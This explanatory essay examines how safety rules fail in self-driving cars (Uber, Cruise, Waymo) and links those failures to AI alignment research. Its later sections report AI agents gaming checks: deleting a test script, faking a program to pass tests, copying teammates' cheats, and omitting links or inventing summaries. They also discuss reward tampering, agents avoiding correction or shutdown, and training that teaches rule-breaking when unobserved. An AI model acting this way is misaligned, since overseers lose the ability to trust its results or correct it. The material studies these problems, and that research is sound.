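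In Uber's defence, its design made the operator responsible for handling emergencies. The NTSB's probable cause reflects this by putting the operator's distraction first and the company's failings second. But a design that relies on a person in emergencies also has to keep that person attentive, and Uber's did very little to ensure this.

Several different changes could each have prevented the death, so assigning the specification a percentage of the blame would be misleading. An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car despite its software. Volvo's braking system would probably have saved Herzberg even with the operator distracted, although it too would have had less than a second and a half to act.

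## Can a rule added for safety cause harm?

Uber's one-second wait was a safety rule, but in Tempe the car covered most of its remaining stopping distance while it waited. Similar rules have gone wrong in robotaxis, which have no driver to step in. In 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street while following a rule meant to reduce danger after a crash. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children, because of a feature meant to keep the cars out of buses' way.

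### Pulling over after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human driver hit her at about 22 mph and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The car braked too late, hit her at nearly 19 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. According to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, it started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

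Cruise had designed its cars to limit danger and disruption after a collision, often by moving out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the same software, the collision detection subsystem, detected collisions and chose the response. The car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe it seemed.

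Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Cruise published a summary of the findings, and the blogger Dan Luu quotes from the consultancy's heavily redacted report. Several errors led to the decision:

1. The software's record of the woman's position was inaccurate, so at the moment of impact it placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
2. It therefore classified the crash as a side collision.
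3. A side collision called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.
4. Because of a mapping error, the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane, where pulling over would achieve very little.

Carrier Management (2024) reported that a camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped dragging her after 20 feet because of a different safety rule, which also acted on a wrong diagnosis. One of the wheels was spinning against her leg, and the software took the mismatch in wheel speeds for a faulty sensor. Without that error, the car might have kept going for up to 100 feet.

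Nobody disputed that the car should have stayed still. At a meeting with regulators the day after the crash, someone remarked that moving was the last thing anyone would want with a pedestrian under the car. The participants later disagreed about who had said it, but none recalled an objection. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* suggests that Cruise may have made its cars so quick to pull over because people had criticised its robotaxis for getting stranded and blocking streets. Remote operators connected to the car's cameras within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

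Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated from past driving data and simulations that the flaw could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then updated the subsystem and reported that a car with the new version would have stayed still in the October crash.

Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, that result covers only one known case. Showing that the update had lowered the *rate* of such events would take far more driving. If the old software misfired once every *M* miles on average, its chance of driving *N* miles without misfiring would be

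$$P(\text{no misfire}) = e^{-N/M}$$

If *M* were 10 million, even the old software would have a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without an incident. The new software would therefore need to drive about that far without one before its record was strong evidence that it was safer. If *M* were 100 million, it would need about 300 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. It had ceased operations by the time the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

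### Driving past school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and must stay stopped, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars were supposed to do this, but they also had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), while a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes registered that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

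The features already existed, but they began to cause this behaviour only after Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys the new prediction method |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
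| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the software in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the update |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more stopped school buses in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new investigation into whether the update worked |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the flaw and knew of no collisions. But Austin's school district reported five incidents in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout didn't finish until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says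 Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

On 12 January, an empty Waymo car coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent got it wrong.

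Waymo believed that its updated cars handled stopped school buses better than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. They may disagree partly because Waymo was describing the new software and Koopman was judging the whole record.

The new federal investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents in its first investigation happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. It is now investigating whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*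 (2026). NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply could both be true if the problem continued into the winter and then stopped. The lack of citations is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and many buses have no camera to record who passes them.

### What does a patch repair?

According to Waymo's December recall, the update makes the car prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. That resolves the conflict between those two rules, but it can't help when the car has the wrong information about the bus, as it did after the agent's answer in January.

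A patch can also stop working when something else changes. The priority-vehicle features had caused no known trouble with school buses until Waymo changed the prediction software, so testing the features on their own would not have exposed the danger. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because fifty rules form 1,225 pairs and each new software release could change how the rules in any pair interact.

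Waymo's record in freeway construction zones shows how similar failures can return. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed sections of freeway in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's June update addressed both and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways across the country, which prevents the failure but gives up freeway driving.

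Two days after withdrawing, Waymo filed two recalls, one over the closed freeway lanes and one because its cars didn't always stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, considers situations like these the hard part of driving, because people constantly improvise with waves, nods and glances. He expects companies to solve them "recall by recall", as they meet them.

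Learning from incidents works well for a fleet because a software update reaches every car, whereas human drivers learn very little from one another's mistakes. It works less well for rare situations. Suppose a fleet's software has ten flaws that each cause an incident every million miles, and a thousand that each cause one every billion miles. Together they cause 11 incidents per million miles, and fixing the ten common flaws prevents 10 of them. But the remaining incidents come from a thousand different flaws, and a company that learns only from incidents has to wait for each flaw to cause one. After 220 million miles, about what Waymo has driven, only about a fifth of those flaws would have caused an incident.

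### Categories and reasons

Each of these rules assigns an action to a type of situation, and the designers chose that action for a reason. The rule goes wrong if the software misclassifies the situation or if that reason no longer holds.

| Rule | Likely reason | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over after a minor collision | A stopped car endangers and delays traffic | The collision was frontal, and the car was already in the outermost lane |
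| Move on if a priority vehicle is waiting | Buses should not get stuck | A bus that is loading children is not trying to leave |
| Ask a person when unsure | People recognise things that software misses | The person gave the wrong answer |
| Steer clear of freeway hazards | Hazards cause crashes | The lane that looked clear was closed for construction |

Human drivers make mistakes about categories too, but they usually know what a rule is for. Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post. A driver who stops at a sign on a post may go once the way is clear, but a driver who stops for a school bus has to wait for the sign to fold away, even if no child is in sight. A driver who knows that the bus's sign is there to protect children can work out the difference, while software that has only learned to associate stop signs with stopping and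 then going cannot.

One remedy is to write the reason into the rule. Cruise's software could have allowed the car to move only if it was obstructing traffic and nobody was near or under it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* similarly recommends that a car not move after a crash until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is unambiguous.

But the car has to get that information from its sensors, which had a poor view of a person lying close to it. The designers also need to choose what the car does when it can't tell. Staying still would have been much better in San Francisco, but it could be fatal on a railway crossing. The industry calls the state a car should reach after a problem a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

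### Engineering fault or specification failure?

Many engineers would object that none of this has much to do with giving a machine the wrong goal. flyingpenguin's *AI Apocalypse* takes this view of automated machines that kill people on the road. It argues that everyone involved has much the same objective, and that people die because companies can operate machines with too wide a margin of error and too little accountability.

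The Cruise crash fits this objection well. Cruise's software already had a suitable response to a frontal collision, an emergency stop. If the subsystem had located the impact correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. On this view, Cruise needed a better detector and map, and talk of misspecified goals only distracts from that work. The term "specification failure" would also lose its meaning if it covered every software bug that hurt someone.

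The opposing case begins with Exponent's finding that no hardware or software had failed. The car did what Cruise had built it to do. Its designers knew that detectors make mistakes, so their specification included how the car would behave after one. They allowed it to drive off based on an unconfirmed estimate of where the impact had occurred, even though somebody might be underneath. A better detector would make errors in that estimate rarer, but the car would still drive off whenever one occurred.

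Safety engineers divide such problems more finely than either side of this argument does. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that are dangerous even when they behave as specified. Such a system may have a *performance insufficiency*, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles, or an *insufficiency of specification*, such as a rule that calls for too little braking. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a system that can't handle an unusual road sign because nobody included the sign in its specification.

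Ordinary faults seem to be the smaller problem. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an analysis of why automated driving was cut short during supervised tests. Faults accounted for 14% of cases, and the two kinds of insufficiency together accounted for 69%.

One way to tell a bad specification from a bad component is to ask whether the system would have behaved well if every component had worked as written. If the answer is no, better components won't solve the problem.

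The January school bus case passes the test. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if the remote agent had answered correctly, so the immediate failure was the agent's.

Suppose a city bus pulls up behind a Waymo car that has stopped for a school bus. The Waymo is blocking the city bus, so even a perfect prediction system would have detected a priority vehicle waiting. As the recall report describes the old software, the car could then have driven past the children. The new prediction method explains why the school bus incidents began in September 2025, but the software's order of priorities made them possible.

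For the Cruise crash, the answer depends on what "as written" means. The detector failed at its job of reporting where the car had been hit, but its code did what it was programmed to do, which was to work out the location from the woman's tracked position. A more useful version of the test is whether the car would have behaved well if every component had worked as reliably as its designers could reasonably expect. Cruise's design fails this version because its engineers had to expect some misjudged impacts, and the car responded to this one by moving almost at once.

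Waiting a few seconds for the remote operators would have had very little downside, and one of them later reported having seen the pedestrian on the car's bonnet. A defender of Cruise could reply that every design fails under some combination of errors, and that once in 10 million to 100 million miles is rare. That reply would be strong if waiting had a serious downside.

Engineers have less guidance on finding specification failures than on finding weak components. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but does not refer to any method for dealing with insufficiencies of specification.

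## Can an agent obey the rule and still defeat its purpose?

Cruise's and Waymo's rules failed because the software misjudged a situation or put its rules in the wrong order. A rule can also fail when the software applies it exactly as written. This tends to happen when the rule restricts an agent that is pursuing another goal, such as quick trips. The agent's planner rejects plans the rule forbids, or lowers their scores, and then picks the highest-scoring plan left.

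Say a car loses a point for every second its trip takes, and a rule forbids it to pass within 1 metre of a pedestrian. Slowing down or leaving more room takes time and gains no points, so the car's best plan is to pass at full speed with a gap of exactly 1 metre. The engineers may have thought of 1 metre as a bare minimum that the car would rarely come near.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The engineers could add a second rule that the car must slow to 20 km/h within 2 metres of a pedestrian. The best plan might then be to pass at 2.1 metres without slowing, with two wheels in the oncoming lane. If they forbid that too, the car might speed up to get past before the pedestrian reaches the kerb. Each rule removes one plan, and the planner then picks the next best one.

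Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described this pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose plan X scores best by the agent's own criterion, and the designers add a penalty to exclude it. The new best plan is likely to be the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty, because it probably scores well for the same reasons.

His example is an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. It switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug the programmers haven't penalized, then to paying humans to administer the heroin, and then to an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it. Patches seem to work until the system gains new options. Eventually it is capable enough to stop anyone from editing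 its goal, and it considers altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- **The agent searches.** It looks for anything that satisfies its criterion, so blocking one plan leaves the search running.
- **The domain is rich.** Nobody can list every plan that resembles the forbidden one. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose.
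- **The designers can't define exactly what they value.** Chess is rich too, but a program can recognise checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of winning.

The argument partly applies to a self-driving car. City streets are complex, and a weighted sum of progress and penalties does not exactly define good driving. But a planner that only chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds has few options, and engineers can simulate thousands of passes at 1.1 or 2.1 metres from a pedestrian to see what the car does. The argument applies more strongly to agents that can write programs, send messages and spend money.

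Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that this kind of patching looked doomed. But he saw this as an argument against only one design, and doubted that reasonable people would build advanced AI by maximising an explicit goal minus some ad hoc penalties. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich set of options. He thought they would, even if they were designed to act on human approval. Reward functions that combine an explicit goal with penalties are still common in driving research.

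### The more dangerous street scores higher

An agent can obey some rules without serving their purpose because the rules depend on a measurement. Suppose a car earns 10 points for a trip and loses 1,000 for each collision with a pedestrian that its onboard recorder logs. The recorder detects jolts. On street A, which is smooth, it logs 99% of collisions. Street B is cobbled, so the recorder misclassifies many impacts as bumps and logs only 50%. The true risk of a collision is 0.002 per trip on A and 0.003 on B.

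$$\text{Score}(A) = 10 - 1{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.99 = 8.02$$

$$\text{Score}(B) = 10 - 1{,}000 \times 0.003 \times 0.50 = 8.5$$

The car takes street B, although collisions are 50% more likely there. If a fleet moved a million trips from A to B, actual collisions would rise from 2,000 to 3,000. Logged collisions would fall from 1,980 to 1,500, so a manager who saw only the log would think the fleet had become safer.

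Raising the penalty won't make the car choose A. Doubling it to 2,000 points doubles B's lead, from 0.48 to 0.96. Above about 6,700 points, both streets score less than staying parked, so the car stops driving. To change the choice, the engineers have to improve the recorder until it logs more than 66% of the collisions on B.

A car that learned by trial and error could end up on street B because it lost fewer points there, even without any information about cobbles or recorders. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, describes the general problem, in which an agent prefers situations where a sensory error inflates its reward.

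Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that if the reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for doing wrong has the same effect on learning as a penalty for getting caught. Since no overseer catches everything, training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules". Byrnes therefore expects sufficiently capable agents to learn the first strategy. He is mainly concerned with future systems that learn somewhat as brains do, and he concedes that training doesn't always find the highest-scoring strategy. The argument is theoretical, but the example of the two streets shows that its first step doesn't require unusual assumptions.

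### Three ways to keep a clean record

Taking street B is one way to score well without being safe. The car could also pass the danger to somebody else or interfere with the recorder, and the table adds an example of each. "True value" subtracts 1,000 points for every collision the plan leads to, no matter who is driving or whether the recorder logs it.

| Plan | True risk of a collision | Logged against this car | Score | True value |
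|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street A | 0.002 | 0.00198 | 8.02 | 8 |
| Street B | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Drop the passenger on the wrong side of a busy road | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Street B with the recorder switched off | 0.003 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The safest plan has the lowest score. The plans above it have different faults, and each fault needs a different repair.

On street B, the car avoids harm only where someone measures it, a problem that better measurement would solve. The log contains no false entries, and the penalty still discourages the collisions that the recorder detects.

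The car **shifts the harm to another party** when it drops its passenger across the road to avoid a difficult turn. She then has to cross several lanes of traffic on foot. If another driver hits her, a perfect recorder would correctly log the collision against that driver's car. The designers would have to count harm that the car contributes to as well as harm it does itself, and decide how far that responsibility extends.

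A car that switches off its recorder **interferes with the measurement**. This may be the worst of the three, because the penalty stops working altogether. The car could then drive faster still, on any street, without lowering its score.

### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse interference formally. They separate the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intend. If S is the state of the world at time t, Θₜ the reward function then installed in the machine and Θ* the intended one, the two rewards are

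$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_*)$$

An agent can raise the observed reward by changing the world, as the designers hope it will, or by changing the reward function, Θₜ. It can also leave the function alone and feed it false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

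They call tampering an *instrumental goal*, meaning a means to more reward, if the agent can tamper and doing so would raise the observed reward. In their diagrams, arrows show what affects what, leading from the agent's actions to its rewards. If no chain of arrows passes through the reward function, the agent has no motive to change it. An ordinary reward-maximising agent has such a chain.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every future plan by its *current* reward function. Suppose a car considers deleting its collision penalty and then driving recklessly. An ordinary agent would score the reckless driving without the penalty. The redesigned agent, choosing at time k, would replace the future reward parameters Θₜ with its current ones, Θₖ. It would gain nothing by deleting the penalty, because the penalty would still count against any later collisions when it scored the plan.

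Such an agent may also resist its engineers if it expects a corrected reward function to change its later behavior, because that behavior would score badly under its current function. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that plan as though their reward function would never change. They compare the designs in a small grid world, where an agent starts with a faulty function that rewards it for collecting rocks. Visiting the user would correct the function to reward diamonds.

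| Agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Alters its reward function to pay for both, and collects both |
| Uses its present function and anticipates changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores possible changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

Designers can deal with false inputs by basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its latest sensor reading. A car that had switched off its recorder would still believe it had hit someone, so it would lose the points. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

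These results rest on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues also point out that designers still have to write a good reward function after removing the motive to tamper. A car that never touched its recorder would still take street B if its reward function counted logged collisions.

Most agents couldn't do any serious tampering when the paper was revised in 2021, but agents built on language models now can. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in such agents, describes several cases from its tests. After failing for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 Mini, unable to build a database program, read the test file and wrote a fake program that returned the expected answers. Deleting the script resembles changing the reward function, and the fake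 program resembles the GPS bug. These are individual transcripts, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

### What if the agent can read the rule?

Language-model agents read their rules in plain words, but they often break them when a rule stands between them and a passing grade.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark designed so that a model can pass only by cheating. The agents were instructed not to "modify, delete or bypass tests", not to write code for particular test inputs, and to write ABORT and explain why if the task was impossible as specified. An honest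 agent could either abort or submit a correct program and accept the failure.

These are the results for the model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem and the rule, working alone | 7% |
| The same, plus a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A record of teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
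| A record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat | 94% |
| A record in which an AI reviewer had judged a cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The extra sentence in the second row only described how the check worked and didn't permit cheating, yet 30 of 68 agents then broke the rule. One reading is that the sentence led agents to treat acceptance as the objective and the rule as an obstacle.

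Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy a teammate's cheat. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may show the agent a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, which suggests that seeing the method matters too.

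In another experiment, the record included a note that the test was faulty. Copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent that cared whether its program worked would have no reason to satisfy a test it had just learned was faulty.

The results vary widely between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents working on one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

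*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with eight settings, five of which involve no programming. Three of them resemble the car's failures.

| Setting | What the model should do | How it can game the task | Driving counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Give every customer a link to rate the conversation | Leave out the link when the customer is angry | Taking the street with poor records |
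| Sales | Log the sales it has made | Reach its quota by claiming a colleague's sale | Passing the cost to someone else |
| Data entry | Summarise several articles, one of which is missing | Invent a summary that passes a format check | Feeding the measurement false information |

Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. These were leading models from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The study also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. Some of the increase may reflect ability, since the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress to be able to cheat. But the increase also fits the idea that training on checkable answers teaches models to treat passing the check as a goal.

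Telling a model not to use a particular exploit usually helped. It reduced gaming almost to zero in the sales setting but made much less difference in the programming settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues warn that such instructions would probably work less well in real use, because designers wouldn't know every exploit in advance. Designers would again have to forbid one strategy at a time.

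### An agent that shares the goal

All of these agents gain something from a gap in the rule, unlike a driver who doesn't want to hurt anyone. If she learns that collisions on street B often go unrecorded, she still prefers street A, because fewer people get hurt there. She would rank the plans in the earlier table by their true value and ignore the score.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that engineers should build an agent that doesn't search for harmful plans. They should never let it search and rely on a barrier to keep it from finding any, because the search may include plans they haven't imagined. Barriers are still useful as a backup, like the containment shell at a nuclear plant, where nobody plans for the core to melt down.

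This is a good answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem, which assumes that the agent keeps searching for ways around the rule. But nobody knows how to reliably build an agent that doesn't. Arbital illustrates this with an off switch. An agent sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its designers make it want the switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people choose to press it, it may try to influence their choice. The motive keeps returning because it comes from the goal of fetching coffee, which these patches don't change.

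The same reasoning shows why it isn't enough for an agent to share one of our goals. A car that cared only about preventing pedestrian deaths would have no motive to evade a rule against hitting people, but it might have a strong motive to break other rules, including traffic laws, or to resist being switched off, if doing so would save someone. Good motives also wouldn't fix a badly designed rule such as Uber's one-second wait, which caused harm even though no agent was trying to get around it.

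### How could anyone tell?

An agent that shares the goal and one that only avoids the penalty behave the same way when the measurement is good. To tell them apart, testers have to change the measurement while keeping the real danger the same. In the example, they could lower the share of collisions that the recorder logs on street B from 99% to 80%, then 50%, then zero. The car that follows the score switches to street B when the share drops below 66%. A car that shares the goal should stay on street A throughout, if it knows the true risks.

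Testers could also compare an agent's behaviour with and without an explicit ban on some exploit. If the agent already shares the rule's purpose, the ban should make almost no difference. Bans considerably reduced gaming in many of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, so those models fall short by this standard. However, some of them may have failed to identify the behaviour as unwanted. The researchers acknowledge that their settings may contain ambiguities, though in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task.

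Such tests lose much of their value once developers train against them. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If the guards disappear and the front door is open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him want to stay. An agent penalised for failing a test may likewise learn to recognise that kind of test. Testers therefore need to keep some test situations out of training.

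Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments is encouraging, because the agents around it appeared to have broken the rule and got away with it. But the instructions told every agent what to do about an impossible task, so a model could follow them without caring whether the software worked. A harder experiment would leave out both the rule and the instruction to report problems, and check whether the model still told someone that the test was wrong. It would also need many more runs, because a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 84 independent cases without cheating.

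## Can an agent learn the wrong goal from a correct instruction?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its trainers never make a mistake. Suppose a car learns to drive in simulation while a trainer correctly marks each of its actions as right or wrong. The car can still learn a rule that leads it to kill someone on an unfamiliar road, because the marks cover only the situations it met in training.

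### Three rules that fit the same training

The table compares three rules that such a car might learn.

| Situation | Right action | "Brake for people" | "Brake at crossings" | "Brake for people at crossings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a crossing | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Open road, nobody about | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Empty crossing | Drive on | Drive on | Brake | Drive on |
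| Person away from a crossing | Brake | Brake | Drive on | Drive on |

If the training streets contain only the first two situations, all three rules give the right action every time. The trainer has nothing to correct, and another ten million examples of the same two situations wouldn't help. Adding empty crossings would rule out "brake at crossings", but the car could still learn to brake only for people at crossings, in which case it wouldn't brake for a man who steps out between two parked vans.

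Shah and colleagues describe the general case with two learned functions, f₁ and f₂, and a score s. The functions do about equally well on the training data, but one does much worse in the new situation:

$$s(f_1, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_2, D_{\text{train}}) \qquad\qquad s(f_1, D_{\text{test}}) \gg s(f_2, D_{\text{test}})$$

Which function the system learns depends on the network and training method, and partly on chance, because the training score can't determine it. A car may well learn the wrong one and respond to crossings instead of people, because the stripes look much the same everywhere, while people vary in size, clothing and posture, and a parked van may partly hide them.

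### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

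In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had received the correct reward throughout training.

The problem would have been hard to notice from how often the agent got the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The coin was often on the way to the end of the level, so an agent could get it by heading there. Similarly, if 95% of the people who step in front of a car do so at crossings, a car that brakes only at crossings could avoid hitting 95% of them.

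When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Small variations helped less in a second game, where an agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on location until the researchers varied the cheese's position across quite a large area around the corner. A car might likewise learn little from jaywalkers who all cross within a few metres of a crossing.

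In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the gem was the wrong choice only if the designers had intended the agent to seek lines. Similarly, if a car is trained only on pedestrians who are upright and walking, its training doesn't determine whether a wheelchair user counts as a pedestrian.

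### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only for systems that can still do what people intended. They count a system as able to do a task if a little extra training would make it do the task well.

One of their examples is an agent that other researchers built to learn by watching. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed every time, and it gained points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. In training, the agent sometimes shared the space with a guide that always visited the spheres in the right order, so it learned to follow the guide.

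Shah and colleagues then replaced the guide with one that always went the wrong way. The agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its input included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But following the guide had never been a mistake in training, so the agent had probably never needed to check.

When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing useful typically scores about zero, but the agent steadily lost points when it followed the wrong guide. A self-driving car in heavy traffic could similarly learn to stop when the car ahead stops, which usually protects pedestrians too. If the car ahead didn't stop for a group of people, the self-driving car would follow it through them smoothly and at full speed. A car that couldn't interpret its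 camera images might at least stop.

More varied training is the obvious remedy here too, for instance with guides of differing reliability. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several policies that fit the training data and asking a person to decide when they disagree. A car could instead treat disagreement as a warning and slow down, for instance when one policy would brake for the man between the vans and another wouldn't. But a car that slowed down whenever any one of its policies would brake might end up like the robots that froze in crowds.

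It isn't clear how often goal misgeneralisation happens without anyone arranging it. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

### The brake light on the dashboard

Many driving systems learn partly by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to predict what a human driver did from what the driver could see. Even if every recorded action is correct, the network can learn the wrong reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary cars. One is trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, and it learns to brake for pedestrians.

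A short calculation shows why the light is so tempting. Say a recording lasts a minute, with ten images a second, and the driver brakes once for three seconds. That gives 600 images, 30 of them with the driver braking. In each image, the light shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops:

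$$\frac{600 - 2}{600} \approx 99.7\%$$

When the car drives itself, the brake light is off at the start, so the car doesn't brake. Because it doesn't brake, the light never comes on.

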